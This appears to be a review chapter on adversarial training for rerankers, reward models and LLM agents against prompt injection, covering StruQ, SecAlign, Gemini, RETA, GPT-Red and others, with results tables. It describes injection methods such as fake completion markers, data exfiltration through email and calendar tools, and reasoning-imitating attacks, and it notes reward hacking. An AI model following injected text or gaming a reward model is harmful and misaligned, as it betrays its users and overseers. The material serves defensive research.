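| Token swaps | uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, much as GCG does | as for string edits |
| Fluent swaps | replaces words with ones that another language model finds plausible in context | as for string edits |
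| Sentence insertion | adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage or preferred answer | the score rises by any amount |
| Query insertion | adds the user's query to an irrelevant passage | the passage ranks first |

To train against string edits, token swaps and sentence insertions, Tamber and colleagues made one random or gradient-guided change to each text and added a penalty to the usual loss:

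penalty = w × max(0, score of altered text − score of original)²

With w = 10, a passage whose score rises from 2.0 to 2.3 adds 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 to the loss, while one whose score falls adds nothing. A similar penalty for query insertion applies when an irrelevant passage containing the query outscores a relevant one. "Insertion training" below covers both kinds of insertion.

Embedding training takes a single PGD step and trains on both the clean and the perturbed text. Paraphrase training rewards the model for giving a text and its paraphrase similar scores. Tamber and colleagues tested each method at three strengths, and the next two tables use the middle one.

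### Rerankers: protection against edits and insertions stayed separate

The next table shows results for a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters. For the first three attacks, the table gives the average number of edits the attacker needed, so higher is better for the defender. For insertions, it gives the attack success rate, so lower is better.

| Training | String edits needed | Token swaps needed | Fluent swaps needed | Sentence insertion | Query insertion |
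|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| String edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| Token swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Embeddings | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Insertions | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 2.57% |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Robustness transferred well between kinds of edit. Training on string edits more than doubled the number of string edits an attack needed to succeed, and also made token swaps and fluent swaps harder. But it gave no protection against inserted sentences. Those attacks succeeded 23.0% of the time, compared with 21.1% without adversarial training. String-edit training at its weakest setting raised their success rate to 28.9%. Training on token swaps or embeddings changed the rate by about one percentage point or less.

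Insertion training almost eliminated both insertion attacks but made token swaps slightly easier. The attacker needed 48 to 52 swaps at all three training strengths, compared with 62 against the reranker without insertion training.

The perturbation sets help explain this separation. Training on string edits or token swaps alters one small part of a text at a time, whereas an inserted sentence keeps every original word and adds at least five new ones. A reranker can therefore learn not to reward odd spellings or strange tokens without learning to penalise an irrelevant sentence in normal English.

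The retriever showed a similar but less complete separation. Insertion training cut successful sentence insertions from 31.2% to 10.2% and left the number of token swaps needed at 16. Embedding training reduced successful insertions only to 28.2%.

### Reward models: insertion training also helped against edits

The pattern was different for a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

| Training | String edits needed | Token swaps needed | Fluent swaps needed | Sentence insertion |
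|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.33% |
| String edits | 256 | 176 | 71 | 1.79% |
| Token swaps | 226 | 258 | 76 | 2.04% |
| Embeddings | 148 | 123 | 66 | 1.99% |
| Insertions | 163 | 142 | 74 | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 128 | 118 | 61 | 2.23% |
| Combined | 276 | 272 | 83 | 0.03% |

Insertion training made all three kinds of edit harder, more so than embedding training, which changes the whole text slightly. This is clear evidence against a general rule that training on insertions can't protect against edits. Part of the gain may come from having any additional training signal, since paraphrase training also raised all three numbers, though by less in every case.

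Transfer from edits to insertions was weaker. Training on string edits or token swaps slightly reduced successful insertions, but insertions rarely worked on this model even without adversarial training. Embedding training had inconsistent effects. At its weakest and strongest settings, insertions succeeded about 4% of the time, more often than with no adversarial training.

Tamber and colleagues don't explain why the reward model behaved differently from the reranker. The two models differed in role, size and training data, and the attacks on them used different kinds of text. Any of these differences could be the cause.

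### Why a success rate near 100% can hide a gain

Most of the edit attacks eventually succeeded, even against trained models. Token swaps fooled the retriever 100% of the time both before and after combined training, but the average number of swaps needed rose from 16 to 24. The success rate doesn't measure that improvement when every attack still succeeds.

At each step, the search tried 256 variants of a text and kept the best 16. It ran for up to 512 steps, so it could test about 131,000 versions of one text. It had no limit on how much of the text's meaning it could destroy. In one example, a passage about trees ranked first for a question about caffeine after 407 string edits had turned its second half into gibberish.

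A smaller search would have made the defence look much better. The next table shows string-edit attacks on a retriever before and after strong training on string edits.

| Search | No adversarial training | String-edit training |
|---|---|---|
| 64 variants a step, up to 128 steps | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 256 variants a step, up to 512 steps | 99.7% | 78.0% |

The models are the same in both rows. A tester who saw only the results of the smaller search might think the training had nearly solved the problem, while one who saw only the 78% might think it had achieved little. The number of edits is a better measure of the attacker's effort. But it understates the gain when some attacks fail, because Tamber and colleagues count each failure as 512 edits, although the attacker might have needed many more.

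Extra edits also tend to make a text look stranger, which could help a person or a filter notice the attack. This helps less against fluent swaps, which leave the text much more readable. Combined training also protected rerankers and reward models least against these swaps.

The low success rates for sentence insertion come from a less demanding test, which inserted random sentences instead of searching for the ones that would raise the score most. If each sentence had an independent 0.20% chance of working, an attacker who could try 100 of them would succeed about 18% of the time. Independence is unrealistic, since some passages are probably more vulnerable than others, but a determined attacker could clearly do better than 0.20%.

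### Combining the methods

Combined training used string edits, token swaps, embedding changes and insertions. It left out paraphrases, which had given little protection on their own. To save computation, it applied only one randomly chosen edit or insertion to each text, in addition to the embedding changes.

The combined models were the most robust overall, though not against every attack. Attacks needed 178 token swaps against the reranker trained only on swaps, compared with 151 against the combined version. The reranker and retriever trained only on insertions also resisted sentence insertions slightly better than the combined versions did.

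The models gained this robustness without the loss of usefulness seen in the jailbreak experiments. Average task scores rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever, from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, and from 66.9 to 67.8 for the 8-billion-parameter reward model. The 3-billion-parameter reward model's score fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.9. Scoring models can't become safer by refusing to answer, because they have no option to refuse.

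Tamber and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots. This is an adaptive test, because the chatbots' answers change during training to score higher on the reward model. Chatbots trained with the more robust reward models drifted less from their original behaviour, a sign of less reward hacking. Another language model judged their answers better in about 46% of comparisons and worse in 39–43%, a modest but statistically significant advantage.

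Larger models were not reliably more robust. In a separate family of reward models without adversarial training, sentence insertion succeeded 0.46% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter model and 2.01% against the 8-billion-parameter model. The 3-billion-parameter model was the most resistant to edits.

### Inserted text is not always an injected instruction

Sentence insertion resembles prompt injection because the attacker adds text to something the model reads. In an earlier paper, *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) showed that inserted text could fool retrievers, rerankers and language models used as judges, and that it usually did so even when it was potentially toxic. They also trained classifiers to detect the insertions, but the classifiers performed inconsistently on unfamiliar topics and writing styles.

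The inserted sentence succeeds if the model overlooks it or treats it as a sign of quality, so it doesn't have to contain an instruction. An attack described in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) is closer to prompt injection. The attacker hides text in a passage to redefine what counts as relevant, and the ranker follows the new definition and moves the passage up. An attack on an agent with tools succeeds if the agent carries out an injected instruction.

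A model can ignore an injected instruction and still fail a test of how it scores the passage containing it. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, GPT-5.1 had to rate the relevance of a medical passage that began with an order to print a violent sentence. The model ignored the order but gave the passage the highest relevance score. The researchers counted this as a successful attack because the hostile text had not lowered the score.

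## Prompt injection: training on known attacks and testing with attackers that adapt, 2024–2025

An agent that reads an email containing an injected instruction has to ignore the instruction and still finish its user's task. A limit on the amount of text can't separate harmless emails from hostile ones. If the user asks whether a message is a sales pitch, two words at the end ordering the model to answer "no" are an attack, but ten pages of ordinary quoted text are not. If the user wants the message translated, the same two words are legitimate data. Whether text is an injection depends on who wrote it and what the model does with it, which a norm doesn't measure.

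A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing to answer, but an agent that stops working whenever it encounters suspicious text is of little use. Testers therefore report both the attack success rate and the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. An attack counts as successful if the agent carries out the injected task, even if it also completes the user's task.

Three related defences, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, came from overlapping teams at UC Berkeley and Meta. All three train a model on simple injections built from templates.

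### StruQ: separate channels for instructions and data

Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs sent them commands and user data in a single string, so an attacker could write data that the database ran as a command. Engineers fixed this by sending the two separately. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, applied the same idea to language models:

1. A front-end program puts the developer's instruction and the untrusted data in separate fields, marked with reserved tokens. It deletes any copies of these markers from the data, so an attacker can't forge them.
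2. The trainers build a dataset in which at least half the examples are ordinary and the rest have an extra instruction in the data field. The target answer always responds to the real instruction and ignores the extra one.
3. They fine-tune a model on this dataset.

The injected examples follow two templates. The "naive" template adds an instruction from another training example to the end of the data. The "completion" template first adds a fake answer with imitation markers, so that the original task looks finished, and then adds the new instruction. Both templates use a randomly chosen instruction, with no search for the worst case.

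In the main tests, the attacker tried to make the model print a fixed word. The table gives attack success rates on two 7-billion-parameter models. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a language model writes injections and repeatedly revises them based on the target's answers. GCG is the token-swapping attack described earlier.

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
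|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest hand-written attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ stopped almost all the hand-written attacks, including several not used in training, but gave much less protection against attacks that search for an injection that works. Of the injections that TAP, one of these search attacks, generated against the StruQ models, 68% were closely related in meaning to the user's request. The training injections were random requests, so they were rarely related to what the user had asked. Chen and colleagues concluded that the protection from training on generic injections did not fully carry over to injections tailored to the task.

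They also designed an adaptive attack that used markers slightly different from the real ones to get past the filter. It succeeded at most 1% of the time. But it was still a completion attack, a type the model had been trained on, so the test covered only a small part of what an attacker could try.

### SecAlign: training on the wrong answer as well

StruQ's training shows the model the right answer but never the wrong one. In a classifier with few classes, raising the probability of the right class lowers the others. A language model can write so many different answers that making one more likely may hardly affect the one the attacker wants. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore gave each injected input two answers, a desirable one that follows the user's instruction and an undesirable one that follows the injection. They trained with direct preference optimisation,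 a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one answer to another:

loss = −log σ(β × [change in log-probability of the desirable answer − change in log-probability of the undesirable answer])

Both changes are relative to the model before this training, β is 0.1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the desirable answer's log-probability by 5 and lowers the undesirable answer's by 15, the difference is 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. On Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the undesirable answers fell to about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign.

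SecAlign used the naive template for 90% of its injections and the completion template for 10%, always at the end of the data. Its objective replaces the inner maximum of adversarial training with a fixed attack A:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of L(θ, A(x), y)

The trainers wrote all the injections before training began, so the injections could not be tailored to weaknesses that remained as the model changed. Running GCG inside the training loop would have been closer to the original method, but GCG took over 30 minutes per example. Chen and colleagues estimated that running it on even their small dataset would take thousands of GPU-hours.

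SecAlign reduced the success rate of the hand-written attacks to 0% on all five models tested. The strongest search-based attack succeeded 1% of the time against Mistral-7B-Instruct and 8% against Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 27% and 45% for StruQ. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the defence would generalise to unknown attacks. On a second benchmark, the defence depended somewhat on the training template, since injections at the start of the data succeeded 11.0% of the time and those at the end 6.5%.

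### Meta-SecAlign: keeping the agent useful

SecAlign's training examples always put the injection last, which did more harm to larger models. An agent's input usually contains a system message with general rules, followed by the user's request. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter model trained with SecAlign had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which was often the user's. In one example, it returned an empty answer when the user asked it to read a file and adjust a rent payment.

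They changed the injections so that 45% came at the start of the data, 45% came at the end, and the other 10% were completion attacks. They also replaced answers from an older model with answers that the model itself had written before the training, one to the clean request and one to the injected instruction alone. This kept the training from changing the model's style for reasons unrelated to security.

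The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. All rows except the first give attack success rates. AgentDojo is a simulated workplace where agents use tools such as calendars and messaging. InjecAgent hides instructions in data that the model retrieves through tools, and SEP tests thousands of different injected tasks.

| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, user's tasks completed without an attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
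| AgentDojo, static attacks | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent, static attacks | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| SEP, static attacks | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, GCG | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% on AgentDojo is weak evidence of protection, because the agent hardly did anything. Meta-SecAlign kept the protection and completed far more tasks than the undefended model. That increase was specific to this Llama model, which had tended to repeat tool calls or fail to produce a usable one. Chen and colleagues could not explain why the training fixed this. On three other models, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell by 1 to 2 percentage points.

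The training examples were general instructions with no tools, so the low success rates of static attacks show that protection carried over to agents' tasks. Protection carried over much less well to a new way of finding attacks, since GCG still succeeded nearly half the time against the 70-billion-parameter model and 20.7% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Twelve defences against attackers that adapt

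GCG is a general-purpose attack that its users had only lightly adapted to prompt injection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, with attackers that tried something, looked at the result and revised it. They used four kinds of search:

- **Gradients.** GCG, used against only one defence because gradient attacks on text are unreliable.
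- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposes an injection, sees the defended system's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. Training on the scores from many such sessions makes the attacker model better at the task.
- **Guided search.** One language model rewrites promising injections and another comments on the results, while a program keeps the best candidates for further rewriting.
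- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges.

Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
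| StruQ | trains on template injections | every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | trains on template injections with a right and a wrong answer | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | use a separate model to detect injections | over 90% |
| PIGuard | uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the data stop a model from repeating a secret word | every case tested |
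| MELON | reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Attacks had succeeded far less often in static tests. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate. Adaptive attacks also succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against the other two defences, which targeted jailbreaks.

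Most of the successful attacks on StruQ imitated a message from whoever had set up the system. Against prompt sandwiching, a typical injection presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help, because the agent already treats the attacker's task as part of that request. The StruQ and SecAlign templates contained little like either approach, since their extra instructions were mostly unrelated questions and tasks. In the terms used for image attacks, these injections fell outside the perturbation set that the templates defined.

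Nasr and colleagues draw the same comparison. Training image models on weak or precomputed attacks did not protect them against better ones. For example, Mądry and colleagues' network trained on one-step attacks scored 0.0% under PGD. Models became robust only when training searched for the worst case, and only to attacks that the search could find.

The attackers in these tests had some advantages that a real one might lack. Against the detectors, for example, the search had access to the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They describe Meta-SecAlign as offering essentially no protection against adaptive attackers, but a 96% success rate isn't enough to establish that. The training may still have made attacks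 slower to find, as it did for the token swaps in Tamber and colleagues' experiments. The results do show that a near-zero success rate for static attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who can keep trying.

People were still better attackers than the algorithms. On a subset of the challenges, the guided search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Hundreds of people competing for prizes had more chances than one algorithm, so this doesn't mean an average person would beat the search. A later revision of *Meta-SecAlign* cites these attacks and acknowledges that the model is still vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

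### Adversarial training for Gemini

Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models on stronger attacks than the Berkeley templates. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat model in which the attacker sends the user an email or a shared calendar event. The conversation contains private information, such as a passport number. When the user asks for a summary, the model reads the attacker's text, which is designed to make it send that information out by email or write it into the shared event.

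The attacker may know roughly what the user will ask but can't see the conversation or the private information, so one text has to work in many conversations. The attacker's problem is

maximise over inserted text t: the average over conversations of [ 1 if the model calls the chosen tool with the private information, 0 otherwise ]

Shi and colleagues used three attacks for testing. In Actor-Critic, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that the target will make the harmful call. Beam Search adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that raise this probability. TAP uses only the target's output, and ranks injections by how closely that output matches the harmful call, character by character. A fourth method, Linear Generation, rewrites successful injections for new situations and can produce thousands, so the team used it mainly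 to create training data.

At least one of the three test attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting against Gemini 2.0 with no defences. Finding a highly effective injection cost less than $10.

### What the fine-tuning gained

The team used these attacks to train Gemini 2.5:

1. They wrote varied conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information.
2. They ran the three test attacks, then used Linear Generation to turn the results into thousands of injections that worked.
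3. They produced a safe answer to each by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept only answers that completed the user's request and ignored the injection.
4. They fine-tuned the model on these answers and also trained it with reinforcement learning.

They included the email tool in training and held out the calendar tool for testing. The table shows attack success rates when the attacks were run from scratch against each model.

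| Tool and model | TAP | Actor-Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, Gemini 2.0 | 99.8% | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| Email, Gemini 2.5 | 53.6% | 40.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Calendar, Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 59.6% | 0% |

The average fall was about 47 percentage points, but it ranged from 5 to nearly 99. Protection against Beam Search's strings of random tokens carried over completely to the calendar tool, while protection against TAP's ordinary sentences barely carried over. Gemini 2.5 also differed from 2.0 in many other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial training. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater ability may have made it easier to attack in natural language, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow injected ones better.

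A static test would have hidden most of this weakness. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, for five tools absent from the training data. The injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but only 18% against Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the newer model's robustness.

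Adaptive attacks don't always find the worst case either. The team also tested eight defences added around Gemini 2.0, such as paraphrasing the retrieved text or asking a second model to check for injections. Attacks optimised against the defended system did worse than older ones in eight of 24 comparisons, probably because some defences gave the search poor feedback, much like gradient masking in image networks. A tester therefore needs both kinds of attack, and the higher success rate is the better estimate of the risk.

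In the calendar test, one of the eight defences did much better than the fine-tuning. It added a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information. The warning reduced TAP's success rate to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0, and from 94.6% to 6.2% against Gemini 2.5, so it provided most of the protection when combined with Gemini 2.5. But the warning fits the attack used in the test unusually well, and it could stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

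The fine-tuning apparently did not make Gemini less capable, whereas adversarial training commonly reduces the accuracy of image classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models of the time on a public leaderboard, but a general leaderboard may not show damage to an agent's tool use, which SecAlign had harmed most.

The calendar tool was held out of training, but no attack family was, because the same three attacks supplied both the training data and the tests. Shi and colleagues accept that any protection against unknown attacks is "unquantifiable" and recommend adversarial training only as one layer of defence. Later teams trained on more varied, newly generated attacks, and attack success rates against leading models have since changed.

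### Are these attacks harder to study than attacks on classifiers?

Rando and colleagues argued in February 2025 that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate in language models than in classifiers. The later Gemini report and tests of 12 defences support much of this argument, but not all of it.

Recognising a successful prompt injection is easier than agreeing on which attacks to include in a test and how to score the user's task. StruQ's main test checked for a fixed word in the model's output, while Gemini's checked whether private data leaked, so their success rates aren't comparable. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing success rates across the 12 defences, which they tested on several benchmarks.

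Rando and colleagues wrote that automated attacks on language models were inefficient and that people found the best ones. Automated search has since improved enough to defeat most published defences, although people still did better in the competition. Better search could also help defenders, because automated attacks can supply thousands of training examples, as they did for Gemini. But defenders still lack a bounded set S to search, so a low loss on the injections that a search finds guarantees nothing about the rest.

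Evaluation has proved as difficult as they expected. One of their concerns was using a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. A defence that blocks every output the same judge would call unsafe automatically gets a perfect score, whatever an attacker can achieve. Nasr and colleagues also found automated judges unreliable and checked their successful attacks by hand.

Another concern was that companies change their systems without notice, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The Gemini results have this problem because they describe the model without the extra safeguards in Google's products. Meta-SecAlign is an exception because its developers released the model's weights. Within about three months after the paper first appeared, Nasr and colleagues had shown that the success rate of attacks against it on AgentDojo could rise from 2% to 96%.

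Rando and colleagues also consider the objection that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, so slower progress is to be expected. They suggest that researchers who want scientific understanding should still work on small, well-defined problems where they can measure progress. SecAlign illustrates a risk in that approach. It scored almost perfectly when the task was to resist an order to print one word, but the same training left a larger model unable to do most of an agent's work.

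## Prompt injection: training on varied attacks and limiting what an agent can do, 2025–2026

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign trained models on a few injection templates, and attackers who searched for other wordings got past both. In 2026, several groups instead trained agents on attacks generated by a second model. These attacks tended to resemble one another, so adding more of them was not enough, and the agents remained less protected against unfamiliar attackers. Other researchers assume that some injections will always succeed, so they restrict what a compromised agent can do.

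### Static and adaptive tests of the same defences

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defences, including Meta-SecAlign, on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used AgentDojo's simulated workplace, with 420 cases for static attacks and 40 for adaptive ones. For each defence, they recorded the success rate of the most effective attack. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the two averages was 11.5 percentage points.

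The gap comes from easier targets as well as stronger, adaptive attacks. Running adaptive attacks on all 420 cases would have taken too many resources, so He and colleagues picked 40 in which a simple static attack had already succeeded against the undefended model.

### When the invented attacks look alike

In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues trained an attacker model against Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning. The attacker earned a reward when the agent completed both the injected task and the user's task. The researchers rewrote the successful attacks as examples of safe behaviour and added them to the defender's training data, which already contained static attacks.

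Once the attacker found a wording that worked, its reward favoured close variants, and its attacks clustered around two of AgentDojo's standard templates. Both present the attacker's task as an important message, and one adds guidance on which tools to call. After the defender trained on these attacks, the success rate of one held-out attack family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. He et al. concluded that the training had not improved robustness to unfamiliar strategies.

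Their averages seem to contradict this. For what appears to be the same model, since its other scores match, average success across five held-out families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But the two templates on which the attacks had clustered were also two of the five "held-out" families. Suppose that success fell to zero for those two, rose to 30.7% for the family that got worse, and stayed the same for the remaining two. The average would be

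(0 + 0 + 30.7 + 25.2 + 46.2) ÷ 5 = 20.4%

This is close to the reported 19.6%, so nearly all of the improvement could have come from attacks that the training data had come to resemble. He and colleagues don't give the separate figures needed to check this.

Genetic Search, an adaptive attack that repeatedly rewrites the most promising injections, still succeeded in 40.0% of cases after the training, down from 57.5%. The training also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed without any attack, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

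### Rewarding the attacker for new strategies

RETA, the method that He and colleagues propose, gives the attacker an extra reward for strategies it has not already used. Counting different strings would not work, because a paraphrase changes the words but keeps the trick. RETA compares descriptions of the strategies instead:

1. A language model describes the strategy behind each injection. One strategy, for example, is to pretend that the current task is finished and then give new instructions.
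2. An algorithm converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and looks for 32 basic strategies that can reproduce them in small combinations. These form a dictionary.
3. When the attacker writes a new injection, another model rates from 1 to 5 how fully the dictionary explains its strategy.
4. The attacker receives a diversity reward of 1 − (rating − 1)/4, in addition to its reward for succeeding.
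5. Every 50 training steps, the algorithm rebuilds the dictionary to include successful injections that had ratings of 1 or 2.

An injection with a rating of 5 earns no diversity reward, while one with a rating of 2 earns 0.75. Once a new strategy enters the dictionary, repeating it earns less reward, which pushes the attacker towards other strategies.

To test the diversity reward, He and colleagues trained a new defender on the attacks from each of five successive phases of attacker training. They then measured each defender's resistance to ChatInject, a held-out family of attacks that imitate the markers separating turns in a conversation. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate rose from 20.0% in the first phase to 25.0% in the last. With the reward, it fell from 50.0% to 20.0%, but the fall looks large mainly because the rate started so high. The two runs finished only 5 percentage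 points apart, which is modest evidence for the reward.

### Checking each action against the user's task

RETA also trains the defending agent to write a short piece of reasoning before each tool call. In this reasoning, it should point out anything in the latest tool output that tries to redirect the agent, and show that the planned action follows from the user's request alone.

An attacker can reword an injection endlessly but can't edit the user's request, so the request is a more stable reference than a learned idea of what injections look like. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent bank transactions, and the subject line of one transaction contains an instruction to change the recipient of a regular payment. The agent needs to read the transactions to fulfill the request, but it doesn't need to change a payment, however the instruction is worded.

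A final stage of reinforcement learning scores the agent on whole tasks. The agent earns one reward for not completing the injected task, a second for completing the user's task, and a third, weighted less, for reasoning that meets the two conditions. An agent that refuses everything does not earn the second reward.

The reasoning seems to account for much of the gain. When He and colleagues added it to the fine-tuning from their pilot, the average success rate of the five static attack families fell from 19.6% to 4.2%, and that of Genetic Search fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. The full method reduced Genetic Search's success rate to 7.5%.

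The table gives averages over six adaptive attacks. The two middle columns show the share of user tasks that the Qwen agent completed.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3-4B | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% | 14.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% | 5.00% |
| RETA | 2.92% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 3.75% |

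The training tasks involved shopping, GitHub and daily life, while the test tasks involved messaging, banking, office work and travel. The protection therefore carried over to new kinds of task. The attackers could also revise their injections after seeing how the defended agent behaved. This is a harder test than most earlier defences had faced at publication.

These percentages are imprecise because they rest on few successes. Six attacks on 40 cases make 240 trials, so RETA's 2.92% on Qwen is seven successes and its 3.75% on Llama is nine. Meta-SecAlign had twelve on Llama, which is too small a difference to rank the two defenses. An attacker could also try all six attacks on each case, which would raise the success rate per case. The best single attack on RETA's Qwen agent succeeded in three of the 40 cases, and the seven successes could involve up to seven different cases, so all six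 attacks together would have succeeded in between 7.5% and 17.5% of cases.

The attacks were also fairly weak. They succeeded in only 32.1% of trials against the undefended Qwen agent, even though He and colleagues chose cases known to be vulnerable. Their best attack on Meta-SecAlign reached a 25% success rate, while Nasr and colleagues had reached 96% with a much larger search. Four of the six attack methods were limited to between 80 and 260 tries per case. RETA might do better than Meta-SecAlign against a more persistent attacker too, but these tests don't show by how much. Neither model had more than 8 billion parameters.

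In the failures He and colleagues inspected, the agent sometimes wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. At other times it rejected data the user's task required, such as a detail it was supposed to look up. The reasoning also increased Qwen3-4B's average time on office tasks without an attack from 4.4 to 11.3 seconds.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

RETA's attacker practises on an undefended model that never changes, whereas the original form of adversarial training always attacks the current model. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a method closer to the original. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent, as OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains. To train GPT-Red, a general-purpose attacker, it used about as much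 computing power as it spends on reinforcement learning for one of its main models. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The system picks a task, an attack goal and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email or a web page. The goal might be to send a secret key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red drafts an injection, tries it on the defending model, looks at what happened and revises it.
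3. Automatic checks reject injections that break the rules, for example by altering text that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defending model continues its task with the final injection in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Training then updates both models.

When OpenAI used a single defender, GPT-Red's attacks narrowed to a few strategies, as also happened in the RETA pilot, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to look for each model's particular flaws. One of its more elaborate attacks imitates the defender's reasoning, including an invented policy, and the defender then treats the attacker's conclusion as its own.

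GPT-Red also found more working attacks than people had in the same scenarios, which came from a 2025 prompt injection competition. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, people had done better than automated search. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still come up with kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't. In a real-world test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

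OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. It trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. It also held out all coding tasks and one dataset from each domain, such as web search, for testing. The share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% on every held-out set and reached 89% on the best. These sets were deliberately difficult, and grading errors made a perfect score impossible on some of them. Even so, anyone who can find attacks that strong can still easily exploit a model that resists only slightly more than half of them.

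The most favourable result comes from a re-run of the 2025 competition with GPT-Red as the attacker, in which fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt and the scenarios were new, but it had also supplied the training data, so the figure is weak evidence of robustness to attackers that use different methods. The injections that people had written for the competition all failed, but they had been written to attack older models, so for GPT-5.6 this was a static test. Real attacks should be harder, however, because OpenAI's products have extra safeguards that the re-run left out.

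### A familiar attacker and an unfamiliar one

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of attacker matters. They trained Qwen3.5-9B against an attacker built from the same model. This attacker can inject text several times during one task. If the agent ignores an instruction in a web page, the attacker can revise it in response and put the new version in the next tool result.

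The two models first trained together, each against current and earlier versions of the other, so that the defender kept training against old attacks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are more capable, then carried out tasks while the trained attackers tried to hijack them. The group kept runs in which these models finished the task safely, and fine-tuned the defender to imitate those runs. The table gives attack success rates after each stage.

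| Stage | Attacker built from the same model | GPT-5.4 as attacker, on the AgentLAB benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| After training together | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| After imitating the stronger models | 0.2% | 14.1% |

The last stage almost eliminated successful attacks by the familiar attacker but made little difference against GPT-5.4. Both the tasks and the attackers differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it does show that 0.2% is far too low as a general estimate of the risk. Zhang and colleagues list the shared base model as a limitation.

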